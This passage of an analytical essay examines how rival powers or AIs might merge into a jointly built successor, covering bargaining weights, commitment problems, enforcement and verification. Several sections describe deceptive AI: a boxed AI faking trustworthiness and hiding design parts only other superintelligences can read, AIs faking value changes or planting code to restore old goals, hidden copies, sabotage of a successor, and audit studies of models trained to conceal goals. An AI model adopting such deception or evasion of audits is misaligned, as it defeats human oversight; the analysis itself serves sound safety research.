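| A bet on evidence that neither can alter | 75 | 50 |
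| A bet on strength after both have had time to arm | 49 | 34 |

The last bet is the same as the original arms race, so each party again spends 16 on arms. If only half the prize were at stake, each would spend 8. A party would expect to gain from the bet only if it were confident enough to have refused equal weights.

The theorem covers only systems whose creators have no further influence over what happens, so the last bet doesn't strictly follow from it. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually keep some influence, and they leave this case to future work. But parties that applied the rule without noticing the assumption would write the bet into their contract.

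Two AIs that hand everything to a joint successor can influence the evidence only until the handover. But states that build a shared system continue to exist beside it, with their own laboratories and power stations, so they could keep trying to win the bet for years.

### Giving up the bets

Parties can avoid this by keeping their weights fixed whatever the system observes, but in the table, each then gives up a bet that it values at 75 for a certain 50. Critch argues that parties must either accept shifting weights or give up such gains.

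Parties that dislike risk give up less with fixed weights. If both have logarithmic utility, the rule gives 75 units to the side that turns out stronger and 25 to the other. Each party values that bet as much as a guaranteed 57 units, so it gives up only 7 units by accepting fixed weights.

Whether these gains are real is also debatable. The two parties can't both be 75% likely to be stronger, and the bet creates no resources. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* uses the economists' term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people favour the same plan for contradictory reasons. If the true odds are even, the logarithmic parties' bet is worth only about 43 guaranteed units to each, less than the 50 they would get from fixed weights.

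Mongin and Pivato describe this as a conflict between respecting what everyone prefers before uncertainty is resolved and respecting what everyone prefers afterwards. A group facing uncertainty can't in general do both. An even division between linear parties meets the second standard, because any other division would leave one of them worse off.

A stronger reason to include a bet is that very confident parties may not sign without one. If each is 90% sure it is stronger, each demands 58 units, and only a bet can satisfy both. If the side that turns out stronger gets 60 units and the other gets 40, each expects 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58, which is just enough.

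Such a bet is safe only if neither party can alter the evidence and neither already knows what it shows. Sealed records from before the talks might qualify, as long as neither side had read them or expected them to count. An unsolved technical question might also qualify if its answer would have favoured one side's approach to AI. These conditions are hard to meet, so fixed weights are a sensible default, with a small bet added only when the parties can't otherwise agree.

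A system with fixed weights can still judge what is good for each party by that party's own beliefs, instead of averaging the parties' beliefs. It leaves out only the adjustment of the weights for successful predictions. With equal weights, such a system would open Dai's safe, provided that the contents go to the AI whose guess was right.

Fixed weights may also be easier to keep. Critch and Russell note that their contracts help negotiations only if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. A party whose weight has fallen to a small fraction of its rival's has much more to gain by breaking the agreement than one that still has half.

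### Merging goals or merging a procedure

All of this assumes each party can supply a finished utility function. Governments don't have one, and Critch regards stating one explicitly as notoriously difficult even for an individual. He expects machines will have to learn people's utility functions, and probably their beliefs too. The parties could therefore agree on a procedure for later reflection instead of a list of final goals. The contract might give equal weight to what each of the two countries' people would endorse after better information and long discussion.

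Final goals are easier to inspect, because each side can see before signing what the system will pursue. But if a party has described its values badly, the system will keep pursuing the wrong goals. A procedure leaves room to correct the mistake. Reflection might also bring the parties closer together, or at least settle some of their factual disagreements, which would leave them less to bet on.

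Setting the weights is difficult because nobody has seen the parties' final utility functions yet. The parties can agree in advance on a rule such as scaling each function from 0 to 1, but the shape of a function also affects what its owner gets. Suppose both parties start with square-root utility and equal weights, so each receives half the universe. Party 2 then reflects and decides that it values every unit equally. Its function still runs from 0 to 1 and its weight is unchanged, but the merged system now gives it three quarters of the universe.

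A party could therefore gain by steering its reflection towards values that would get it more resources, or by misreporting the result. An honest party could lose half its share because its rival sincerely changed its mind. This would undo much of the purpose of agreeing on terms early, since the parties would still be competing, over values instead of arms.

The parties can prevent this by fixing each party's share of resources instead of its weight, and using each share for whatever its owner values after reflection. Party 2 could then change its mind without taking anything from party 1, though the two would lose some of the gains from a full merger.

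Alternatively, the parties could agree to have their representatives deliberate together and the system follow the result. That would remove the need to compare two utility functions, but the parties would then have to bargain over the rules for deliberation, such as who takes part and what happens if the representatives can't agree.

A procedure also needs rules about who may correct the system. If one government wants to be able to revise the shared system and the other wants the system's objective permanently fixed, they have to settle that before agreeing on a procedure. Each will also want to know whether the other could change the weights by revising the system, since that power would be worth competing for.

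## Keeping the merger in force once one side is stronger

Suppose the two parties in the worked example merge on equal terms, and party 1 then turns out to have the four-to-one advantage. It gets 50 inside the merger. If it leaves and both sides arm, it nets 64. It will therefore stay only if leaving also brings some other loss greater than 14.

The figure of 14 applies only if the weaker party can still arm in response. If it can't, because it has given up its weapons or its rival already has a decisive strategic advantage, the stronger party could take nearly all of the 100, and only a loss of about 50 would deter it from leaving the merger. But a war that destroyed a quarter of the prize would again leave the stronger party with only 48, so it would have no reason to break away.

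A party that knows it is stronger no longer needs insurance, but dislike of risk can still make it cautious. In the US–China model, a country that would accept an equal split even with a 92% chance of winning would also keep an equal split already in place, unless its attempt to take everything had less than about an 8% chance of failing.

### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) identified the commitment problem, alongside private information, as a reason for rational states to fight. Two states may both prefer a deal to fighting but be unable to bind themselves to keep it.

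*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is strong now but expects to weaken can use its strength to lock in a large share. To dissuade it, the rising state has to promise it at least as much, but will want to break that promise after becoming strong. The declining state foresees this and fights while it is still strong.

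Suppose countries A and B will divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year. A war would give the winner everything from then on but destroy a quarter of it. A would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year and only a 20% chance next year. If A fights now, it can expect 80% of 150 units, or 120. If it keeps the peace, B can give it at most 100 this year. Next year B will concede only what A could then expect from fighting, which is 20% of 75, or 15. Peace therefore gives A at most 115, so A fights, although both would do better under a deal that B kept. If A's chance of winning fell only to 40%, B would have to concede 30 next year, and A could get up to 130 from peace.

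Neither country in this example hides anything or misjudges the odds, so sharing information wouldn't help. Powell thinks commitment problems explain some wars that secrecy explains poorly. In 1939, for example, Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

An early merger is therefore also in danger from the side that is falling behind, which may attack first because it expects the stronger side to leave. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing towards superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of the commitment problem.

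Risk-averse parties also gain more from an early merger when the shift in power is larger, because the loser would have more to lose. In the worked example, a party with an advantage of a nets 100·a²/(1 + a)² by arming, and its rival nets 100/(1 + a)². For a party with logarithmic utility, an even chance of either payoff has a certainty equivalent of 100·a/(1 + a)². The table compares this with the 50 that each party gets from equal weights.

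| Advantage | Stronger side nets by leaving | Extra cost needed to hold it | Each risk-averse side's gain from merging early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 44 | None | 28 |
| 4 to 1 | 64 | 14 | 34 |
| 10 to 1 | 83 | 33 | 42 |

If the stronger side's advantage is less than about 2.4 to 1, it has no reason to leave the merger, because it would spend more on arms than it would gain. Beyond that point, the shifts in power that make the agreement more valuable beforehand also make it harder to keep.

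### Insurance without a court

Villagers in poor countries often insure each other without enforceable contracts. A household with a good harvest helps one with a bad harvest and expects help when their luck is reversed. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) models two people in this position. Either can leave at any time, keep what they have and do without insurance from then on. Each stays only while future help is worth more to them than what they would save by leaving.

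The worked example extends to this case if a new prize of 100 arrives every year and both parties are equally likely to have the four-to-one advantage each year. If either party leaves, they have an arms race every year from then on. A party that leaves when it is stronger gains 14 that year, but in every later year it nets 34 on average instead of 50, a loss of 16. Equal shares will hold if both parties value each year at 47% or more of the year before.

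If the parties are less patient, they can still share partially. Suppose each values next year at only 30% of this year. They can keep the agreement going by giving a little over 57 units to whichever side is stronger that year and the rest to the other. They still spend nothing on arms, and the weaker side gets about 43 units instead of 4. But being stronger is now worth about 14 units a year, so each party has some reason to try to become stronger.

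In Kocherlakota's model, a party that gets a larger share because it was tempted to leave keeps that share until its partner is tempted to leave. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) tested this kind of model on data from three Indian villages. The model explained how households' consumption responded over time to changes in income, but not how consumption was distributed between households.

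Villagers can rely on their luck changing, but a lead in AI might last. If the stronger side has probability s of still being stronger the next year, equal shares hold only if both parties value each year at least 14/(46 − 32s) times as much as the year before.

| Chance that the stronger side is still stronger next year | Lowest value of next year, relative to this year, at which equal shares hold |
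|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.98 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

When the lead is permanent, patience doesn't keep the merger in force, because the stronger side will never need its partner's help. A split of 64 to 36 could still survive, since the stronger side would get no more by leaving. The parties could agree to this split before knowing which of them would get the 64, and each could still expect 50 on average. But being stronger would then be worth 28 units, and the agreement would last only while the weaker side could still arm.

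### Making it costly to leave

If future dealings aren't enough to keep the stronger side in the merger, the parties need another way to make leaving unattractive. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers several methods for the United States and China.

#### Balanced growth with retaliation

The two sides could agree to grow in proportion, so that neither gains much on the other. Each would watch the other and retaliate against small breaches before they add up. This would replace one decisive choice with a long series of smaller ones, as in the insurance models.

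The method works only if each side can see what the other is building, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The American and Soviet treaties that limited nuclear arsenals relied on satellites and, later, on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences to keep both countries vulnerable to retaliation. Similarly, AI powers might preserve some way to disable each other's systems.

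Balanced growth is most likely to fail because one side secretly grows faster than agreed, and faster progress leaves less time to catch it. Suppose both sides have agreed to double their capability every four months, and one secretly doubles its own every two. After about five months, it will have a lead of 2.4 to 1, which is enough to make leaving the merger worthwhile. Inspectors would have to find the breach early enough for the other side to respond before then.

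Another problem is that parties may prefer a war to the permanent expense of deterring one, as Powell shows for states. If two evenly matched linear parties split 100 units a year, and a war would permanently destroy a quarter of them, each could expect 37.5 units a year from fighting. Both would then prefer war if each had to spend more than 12.5 of its 50 units a year on deterrence. This assumes that the winner would never need to guard against anyone again.

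#### AI systems that bind their own side

A party might instead give AI systems control of some of its weapons or infrastructure and build them to follow a fixed policy. Like the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for nuclear war, they could retaliate against a rival's breach even when retaliation no longer benefited anyone, but their response would be proportionate to the breach. Or they could damage their own side if it broke the deal. In the example, damage of slightly more than 14 would be enough to keep the stronger party in the deal.

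Proportionate damage is also safer if the system makes a mistake. An owner whose device has a 5% chance of misfiring would lose 0.75 units on average if it destroyed 15 units, and 2.5 if it destroyed the owner's whole share.

The rival has to be able to confirm that the device will do this, but a government could install a harmless copy for inspectors to examine. Each side therefore still has to find out what the other is doing, though it now has to check only a few systems rather than a whole economy. The device also has to withstand technology that didn't exist when its owner built it. A party that becomes stronger will probably do so by developing better AI, which it could use to disable the device.

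#### A jointly built enforcer

If the two countries built a joint military force under AI control, whichever side broke the deal would face both its partner and the force.

The force wouldn't have to be stronger than either country. In the worked example, it would only have to reduce the leaver's advantage from 4:1 to below 2.4:1, which means making the weaker side's arms about two thirds more effective. But it would have to keep pace as both countries grew, so neither could be allowed to stop funding it.

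An enforcer strong enough to be credible is also worth capturing. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that putting AI systems in control of the enforcer could reduce this danger, because two parties designing those systems together could make the systems' motives easy to verify and hard to alter. That is plausible while the enforcer is being built, but afterwards it still needs repairs, new software, power and somewhere to keep its weapons, and each of these gives somebody access to it.

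#### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose preventing the shift in power instead of punishing the side that exploits it. They think disarmament suits nuclear weapons better than AI. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something more useful, but one that gives up advanced AI also loses the technology's medical, scientific and economic benefits.

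Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a leader could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its best model. But a promise to share isn't credible on its own, because either country could hide its best model and hand over a worse one.

Goldstein and Salib propose that the two governments merge a leading laboratory from each country, recruit the best researchers and give the new laboratory more computing power than any other. As long as the laboratory remains the best in the world, each country knows it has access to the best AI. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power used to run the models roughly equally, since an equally good model is of little use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as the other.

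If this worked, both parties would have similar power and neither would gain by leaving the merger. In the worked example, a party with no advantage nets 25 by arming, half of what it gets from the merger.

The credibility problem returns if either country can run a secret laboratory, which could start from the joint laboratory's latest model and improve it. The joint laboratory would need a large enough lead in talent and computing power that no hidden project could overtake it. The equal split of computing power is also hard to secure, because a government can seize the chips within its borders. The proposal also leaves each country with its own version of the model and its own aims, so the countries would share the technology without merging their objectives.

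The parties could combine these methods, which would help most if the methods failed for different reasons. But secret work by either country would threaten most of them at once. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* presents an uncertain but, on balance, hopeful view of whether a deal between great powers would hold.

### A successor that leaves nobody to defect

All of these arrangements leave two parties in place, each with something to gain by breaking away. In the merger Dai proposed, the original AIs hand over everything to a joint successor. If they then shut down, neither is left to collect the 64.

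The two AIs would first agree on a design for the successor, then build it in a place that both can watch. They would transfer their resources to it gradually, and finally both originals would shut down. They can also design the transfer so that an AI that departs from the plan helps its rival, for example by having the successor give less weight to that AI's objectives.

This largely replaces the problem of keeping an agreement with the problem of building a system correctly. The successor contains no rival that could learn it was stronger and reconsider. The agreement has to be enforced only from the start of the transfer until the originals can no longer undo the transfer.

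#### The risk during the transfer

Handing over resources is dangerous because it changes the balance of power. Powell finds that bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power can lead to war by the same mechanism as other large shifts in power. The advantage of striking first can also lead to war this way, because a side that holds back lets that advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large, rapid shift in power (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007).

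Gradual transfers keep each shift in power small. Suppose two linear parties start with 50 units each, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of the resources they still hold. If party 1 goes first and hands over 10 units, party 2 has 50 against 40, or a 56% chance of winning. If a war would destroy a quarter of everything, party 2 could expect about 42 units from attacking, less than the 50 it gets by continuing. It would attack only if party 1 had handed over more than 25 units.

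The largest safe first transfer is the amount a war would destroy. If fighting would destroy only 5 of the 100 units, party 1 shouldn't hand over more than 5 at once. A decisive strategic advantage lets one side win quickly and with little destruction, so the parties most worried about such an advantage would have to make the smallest transfers.

The successor is weakest early in the transfer, when it holds little and the originals could still fight over it. Later it can defend itself, and like the enforcer, it becomes strong enough to hold the parties to the deal well before it controls everything. If neither original has anything left to use by the last step, the order in which they shut down should matter very little.

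Hidden resources can defeat this, especially if an AI leaves a copy of itself running on computers its rival doesn't know about. The parties might also learn which of them is stronger partway through the transfer. If party 1 discovered its four-to-one advantage while the successor was still weak, it would have the same reason to leave as before. The parties therefore need to agree on the weights and complete most of the transfer before they learn who is stronger.

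#### When governments remain

After two governments build a joint successor, they still have their territory, their armies and engineers who know how to build another AI. To keep the merger in force, the successor would have to watch what both countries built and be able to stop them, so the governments would have to give up a good deal of control over their own affairs.

The two governments would also have to decide who could shut the system down. If either could do so alone, each could threaten a shutdown to demand better terms, which would bring back threat advantage. Requiring both to agree would remove this threat, but either could then refuse a shutdown needed to correct a serious fault. If neither could shut it down, both would depend entirely on having built it correctly.

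A government might also break the agreement through AI agents. *Law-Following AI 3* warns that agents not bound by law could undermine agreements between nations. A state could keep its promises publicly while agents broke them on its behalf, so the successor would have to police the agents as well as the officials.

### Whether to honour a deal made in ignorance

Enforcement would matter less if the stronger party chose to keep its word. Counterfactual mugging suggests a reason it might, but in that puzzle a coin decides which side is lucky. Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, asks what happens when a mathematical fact decides this instead.

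Omega, a reliably truthful entity, tells a paperclip-making AI that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because the digit is odd, Omega has given the AI control of a universe that can yield either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have created a universe that could yield either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and put a staple-making AI in charge.

The paperclip AI checks the digit and finds that it is odd. The staple AI then asks it to hand over the universe, arguing that before they knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap control, because swapping gave each an even chance of getting 10²⁰ of what it wanted rather than 10¹⁰.

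#### The case for handing it over

One participant in the discussion that followed argued that under a good decision theory, an AI should do whatever it would have committed to in advance. If the paperclip AI can't yet calculate the digit and has to write a program that will face the choice later, it only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. In the equivalent version of counterfactual mugging, that decision is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. An AI that thinks both are equally likely should take the bet by writing a program that pays.

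If it would be right to write such a program, it seems odd for the AI to act differently merely because it has since done the calculation. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a follow-up post from the same year, extends this argument, saying that an agent should still pay even when it faces a proof that it is on the losing side of the bet.

#### The case for keeping it

The millionth digit of pi is odd and, unlike the result of a coin flip, could not have been different. Another participant argued that the two AIs should coordinate using everything they both know, including the digit. On this view, the staple AI has nothing to offer in the only world consistent with that knowledge, so the paperclip AI should keep the universe.

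Dai also asked where the obligation would end. If an agent must honour deals it would have made without knowing the millionth digit of pi, it might also have to honour deals it would have made without knowing the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2.

The discussion didn't settle the question. The participant who had argued for keeping the universe changed his mind more than once and concluded that he was confused. Dai replied that he was similarly confused.

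#### What the puzzle means for an early merger

Which AI turns out stronger may depend partly on luck, such as an earthquake at a chip factory, and partly on facts that, like the digit of pi, were already fixed but unknown, such as which learning method works better. An AI might therefore honour the deal after losing an advantage through bad luck, but not after discovering that its design had been superior all along.

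Parties that merge early have an advantage over the AIs in Dai's puzzle, which never made a deal and can only argue about the one they would have made. Rivals can commit while neither knows who will be stronger and both expect to benefit. Even an agent that would keep the universe in the puzzle has reason to commit then, as long as it can still bind itself. The case for handing over the universe is therefore more useful as advice to people designing an AI than as a prediction of what an AI will do once it knows it has won.

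Giving up the 14 units also makes sense only if the other side would have done the same with the positions reversed, so each side would need to understand how the other makes decisions. Governments show little sign of reasoning this way, and their successors may feel no obligation at all, so it would be unwise to rely on this kind of honour where enforcement fails.

Dai also raised a practical version of the problem. Two people building an AI together can fix the weights now or have the AI set them later by a formal bargaining rule. If they fix the weights now, the weights will probably look wrong once they know what the AI can achieve. Setting them later allows for better information, but under a rule like Nash's, that information would include which of them is stronger.

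### Outsiders to the merger

When two parties merge, they stop arming against each other but still have a reason to arm against everyone else. If three identical parties compete for the prize of 100, each spends about 22 on arms and nets 11. The table shows what happens if two of them merge and divide their proceeds equally.

| Arrangement | Each merging party nets | Third party nets | Total spent on arms |
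|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 11 | 11 | 67 |
| Two merge and are no stronger than one party | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |
| Two merge and their arms become twice as effective | 22 | 11 | 44 |
| All three merge equally | 33 | 33 | 0 |

If merging doesn't make the pair more effective, the outsider gets most of the benefit, because it now faces one rival instead of two. If it does, the members do much better, but the pair still spends 22 on arms.

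Including the third party would save the rest. It may not get equal terms, since in the last case it would accept anything above 11. It also has to believe that the pair will keep its promise after the third party disarms, which is the same commitment problem with a larger partner.

*Law-Following AI 3* suggests that some nations might give up militarily useful AI in return for security assurances from those that develop it. This would leave fewer competitors, but the nations that disarmed would depend on assurances they couldn't enforce. An outsider could also offer one member of a pair better terms for changing sides. Two governments that merely share an enforcer or a laboratory are vulnerable to such offers, but a joint successor isn't, because it has no separate members to tempt.

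### What AI powers had agreed by October 2026

No public agreement between AI powers commits them to fixed shares of future power or resources, or provides a way to hold the eventual leader to those shares. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't cover such shares. It is also voluntary and can't be enforced in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

The United States and China are still at the talking stage. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted that the two governments had announced the resumption of their dialogue on AI. Before President Xi Jinping's late-September visit to the United States, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, described plans for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the US delegation. It also mentioned a conflicting report that the AI discussion wouldn't take place.

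After the visit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). An incident channel could help each government understand what the other's systems are doing, but it doesn't oblige the one that pulls ahead to share anything.

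Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause development "because the Chinese won't pause." A country would give up much less by pausing than by agreeing to an equal division of the future, and it could resume development within weeks if it caught its rival cheating.

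## Checking what each side's AI values

Governments could check a pause in AI development by watching data centres, chip deliveries and electricity use. A merger would also require them to check what AI systems value, which they can't learn from any of these.

There are three things to check. The parties, whether governments, companies or AIs acting for themselves, may want something other than what they claim. Their existing AI systems may pursue something else, because developers can't yet reliably give a system the goals they intend. And the joint successor may not pursue the objective both sides agreed to.

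Even a successor AI that perfectly follows the objectives it was given will pursue the wrong mix of goals if a party has misstated what it wants. If one side's existing AI has goals of its own, it could sabotage the successor while helping to build it. Both sides may lose everything if the successor is faulty, because neither may be strong enough to correct it after the handover.

### Why the successor may be easiest to check

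Dai gave no argument for his claim that a jointly built successor is easier to verify than an existing AI, but there are good reasons to believe it.

An AI that shows its rival some source code doesn't prove that it runs that code, since it could hand over a harmless program and run another. Even with the right code, the rival may not be able to tell how the AI will behave. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can work out for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. Two AIs building a successor don't need a general method, because they can choose a design simple enough to check and leave out any part that either of them can't follow.

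Both sides can watch a joint successor being built. An existing AI could offer its rival the same assurance about its values only by rebuilding itself from scratch while the rival watched, then moving all its resources into the new copy. Both AIs would have to do this, so proving what the existing AIs value takes at least as much work as building one successor.

Two parties can confirm that two programs are identical without understanding either. They could use this comparison to check whether the successor they switch on is the one they approved, but not whether they were right to approve it.

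#### Neural networks

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a LessWrong post from 2023, objects that such systems may have no explicit utility functions to merge. It compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans. An AI could run a copy of its rival to see how the rival behaves, but according to the post, AIs would probably find it as hard as humans do to contain the copy safely.

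Dai replied that an AI that keeps improving itself will probably end up with an explicit utility function, or some other stable record of its values, because that would protect it from manipulation and gradual changes in those values. Even without one, he argued, AIs could negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise. The closest human equivalent he could think of was having and raising children together, which he expected to be much harder. He also thought that AIs with simple values, such as making paperclips, could merge more easily, which he considered bad news.

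A merger doesn't require writing each AI's objective as a formula. If each AI could isolate the component of its network that ranks outcomes, the parties could train a successor on a weighted average of the outputs of these two components. They would still have to put those outputs on one scale, which is difficult if nobody knows what the numbers mean.

Both sides would also have to find out what the successor had learned. By watching the training, they could inspect the data and make sure nobody swapped in a different network, but they could still misjudge the result. Dai is probably right that the successor is the easiest of the three to check, since its builders see more of it than of each other, but a neural network is still not easy to check.

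### When an untrustworthy system passes the same test

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, explains why it isn't enough for the other side to look trustworthy. He imagines people who have a paperclip-making AI locked in a box and consider releasing it in exchange for half the universe. They don't fully understand its design, but they think there is a 50% chance that it would keep the deal. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than what they would get from the next AI someone builds, so they release it.

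Soares expects the people who release the AI to get nothing. Once free, the AI can see that they were guessing and would have released it whether or not it was going to share the universe with them, so sharing gains it no paperclips. An untrustworthy AI that looks the same as a trustworthy one gets the same deal, and it ends up with twice as many paperclips because it keeps the people's half of the universe. The decision theories that recommend cooperating in puzzles like counterfactual mugging don't help, because they recommend sharing only if the people's decision to release the AI depended on whether it would share.

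An AI that meant to keep its side of the deal would have a reason to make its mind easy to read. But an AI would have an even stronger reason to seem easy to read while planning to cheat. Soares suggests that it could leave a few obscure parts in its design that another superintelligence would understand but humans would not. It could then cooperate with those able to read those parts and betray everyone else.

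He also argues that people who understood an AI well enough to make this bargain could probably build one that shared their values, so they wouldn't need the bargain. This objection is weaker against a merger between rivals, because both would still gain by not fighting even if each knew how to build an AI that served it perfectly.

#### How good a check has to be

The worked example can show how accurate a check must be to make honesty the better choice. Suppose an honest party gets 50 from the merger, and a traitor that passes the check takes all 100. A party that fails the check ends up in an arms race, from which it expects 34. If honest parties always pass, betrayal has the higher expected payoff unless the check catches at least 76% of traitors. If the check wrongly fails one honest party in five, it has to catch about 81%.

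The check can miss more traitors when betrayal would gain them less. If betrayal would bring G units on top of the honest share of 50, and honest parties always pass, the check must catch a traitor with probability at least G/(G + 16), where 16 is the number of units a party loses if the merger collapses. If the parties hand over their resources in stages, so that a traitor could gain only 10 extra units before the next check, the check has to catch only about 38% of traitors.

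Partial verification is therefore useful, provided that little depends on any one check. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes similar terms for deals between humans and AIs whose aims may conflict with human aims. People would set aside a donation to a foundation that serves the AI's interests in return for its help in making later AIs safe. The AI could spend part of the donation when people could partly confirm that it had kept its side of the deal. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until people could judge in hindsight how well the AI had cooperated.

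Two rival powers may have nobody they both trust to hold the escrow. A traitor could also behave honestly through all the early checks and wait for a stage when it could take much more. Checking its past conduct afterward doesn't help if it has already taken control.

#### Which parties this affects

Soares's argument is most serious for a party facing something much cleverer than itself, such as humans bargaining with a superintelligence or a government whose rival has far better AI. AIs of similar ability may understand each other better, though each would also be better at hiding things.

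The argument also assumes that the other side adjusts its behaviour to what the check can detect. Some governments might keep a treaty because of their laws or habits even if nobody could verify it. With such a government, it is useful simply to estimate the chance that it is honest. If a traitor would leave its partner with nothing, signing is better than arming when that chance exceeds 68%.

Dai's joint successor avoids part of the problem, because the original AIs shut down and can't go back on a promise. But the side that understands AI better could hide a flaw in the successor that the other side wouldn't recognise. A side that can't detect such flaws shouldn't hand over everything, however reasonable the agreed objective looks. This is a reason to merge while the two sides are about equally skilled.

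### Misstating values, and changing them

A party can also improve its share without hiding anything in the successor. It can lie about what it wants.

Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack systems agree to equal weights and have to divide the nearby stars and the distant galaxies. To put their utility functions on one scale, each system distributes 100 points between the two regions.

| | Nearby stars | Distant galaxies |
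|---|---|---|
| Paperclip system's real values | 40 | 60 |
| Thumbtack system's real values | 20 | 80 |
| Paperclip system's false report | 10 | 90 |

If both systems report honestly, the successor turns the stars into paperclips and the galaxies into thumbtacks, because this gives the highest total. The paperclip system gets 40 points and the thumbtack system gets 80. If the paperclip system makes the false report, the successor does the reverse. The paperclip system then gets 60 points by its real values, and the thumbtack system gets 20.

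The thumbtack system can respond by claiming 5 and 95, which wins back the galaxies. Each side then has a reason to exaggerate more, until both claim to care only about the galaxies and the successor can't tell who should get what. Not knowing who will be stronger doesn't prevent this, because the lie would help either side.

#### Changing values to bargain better

A good enough inspection would catch a party lying about what it wants, but the party might actually change what it wants before the inspection. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines when an AI would change its own goals. Normally it wouldn't, because an AI that wants to make paperclips would make fewer of them if it came to want thumbtacks instead.

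They expect exceptions mainly when three conditions hold. The AI must expect that changing its utility function will leave it better off by the old one, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. Changing its behaviour alone might not be enough, since others may respond to what it values as well as to what it does.

In one of their examples, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them alters itself so that getting less than $80 would be extremely bad for it, the other will probably let it have $80. If both alter themselves this way, they get nothing.

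In the worked example, each party can expect 34 from arming and would refuse 20, so its rival could demand up to 66 but not 80. Demanding 66 would let a party keep all 32 units that the merger saves. Both parties have a reason to try this before they merge, and if both succeed, the merger fails.

Better inspection makes this problem worse because, while it exposes lies, it also lets a party prove that its stubbornness is real. One remedy is to use each AI's values from before it had any reason to alter them. Developers often keep old versions of their systems, so they might have a suitable copy, but the other side would have to confirm that the copy was genuine.

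#### Faking a change, or undoing it

Miller and colleagues point out that an AI would do better still if it could convince others that it had changed without really changing. It might also change sincerely but leave a hidden program near its code that would later restore its old utility function. The changed AI wouldn't want this, so it would use resources to look for such programs. Other AIs would also know about the danger and trust the change less.

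Each parent could try to hide something similar in a joint successor. Both parents can inspect the successor before switching it on, and once it is running, the successor would have its own reason to search for hidden programs. But if a hidden program served one parent's goals, the other parent would be relying on its own inspectors to find it.

Even an honest change of values can end badly. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance, each now valuing paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Both agree, because they now care enough about thumbtacks to give up every paperclip for the extra thumbtacks. After two changes it accepted willingly, the paperclip maker opposes paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

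The AI could have protected itself by including in the first change a rule against any later change that its original utility function would reject. But an AI that keeps some control for its old values may be harder to trust, because its partner would want to know that those values couldn't also undo the merger.

### What auditors can find

Researchers have started to measure how well auditors can find a goal deliberately hidden in a language model. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal concerning reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its performance is scored) and trained it to conceal that goal. Three of four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

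AI auditors did worse on the same model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, tested an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and examine the network's internals. It succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. Some of the models subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests. Others gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

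| Tools or models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and the most effective extra tool | 58.0% |
| Chat and a technique meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| The hardest group of models, averaged over all tools | 22.2% |

The most effective tool used a second AI to write many different texts for the model to continue. The honesty technique did harm because models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Tools for looking inside the network helped with some models but did slightly worse on average than chat alone with the models trained hardest not to confess.

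How a model was trained therefore made a large difference. A rival controls how it trains its own AI, so it could choose methods that make hidden goals hard to find. Two parties building a successor together could choose methods that make hidden goals easier to find, which supports Dai's claim that the successor is the easiest system to check.

A more capable investigator might do better than these results suggest. But the results could also overstate how well investigators would detect goals that develop more diffusely, since Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to detect.

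*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who saw only a model's outputs missed a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served. Even then, they couldn't cleanly separate loyal models from ordinary ones. In a merger between two powers, each would at least know whose interests to look for.

#### False alarms

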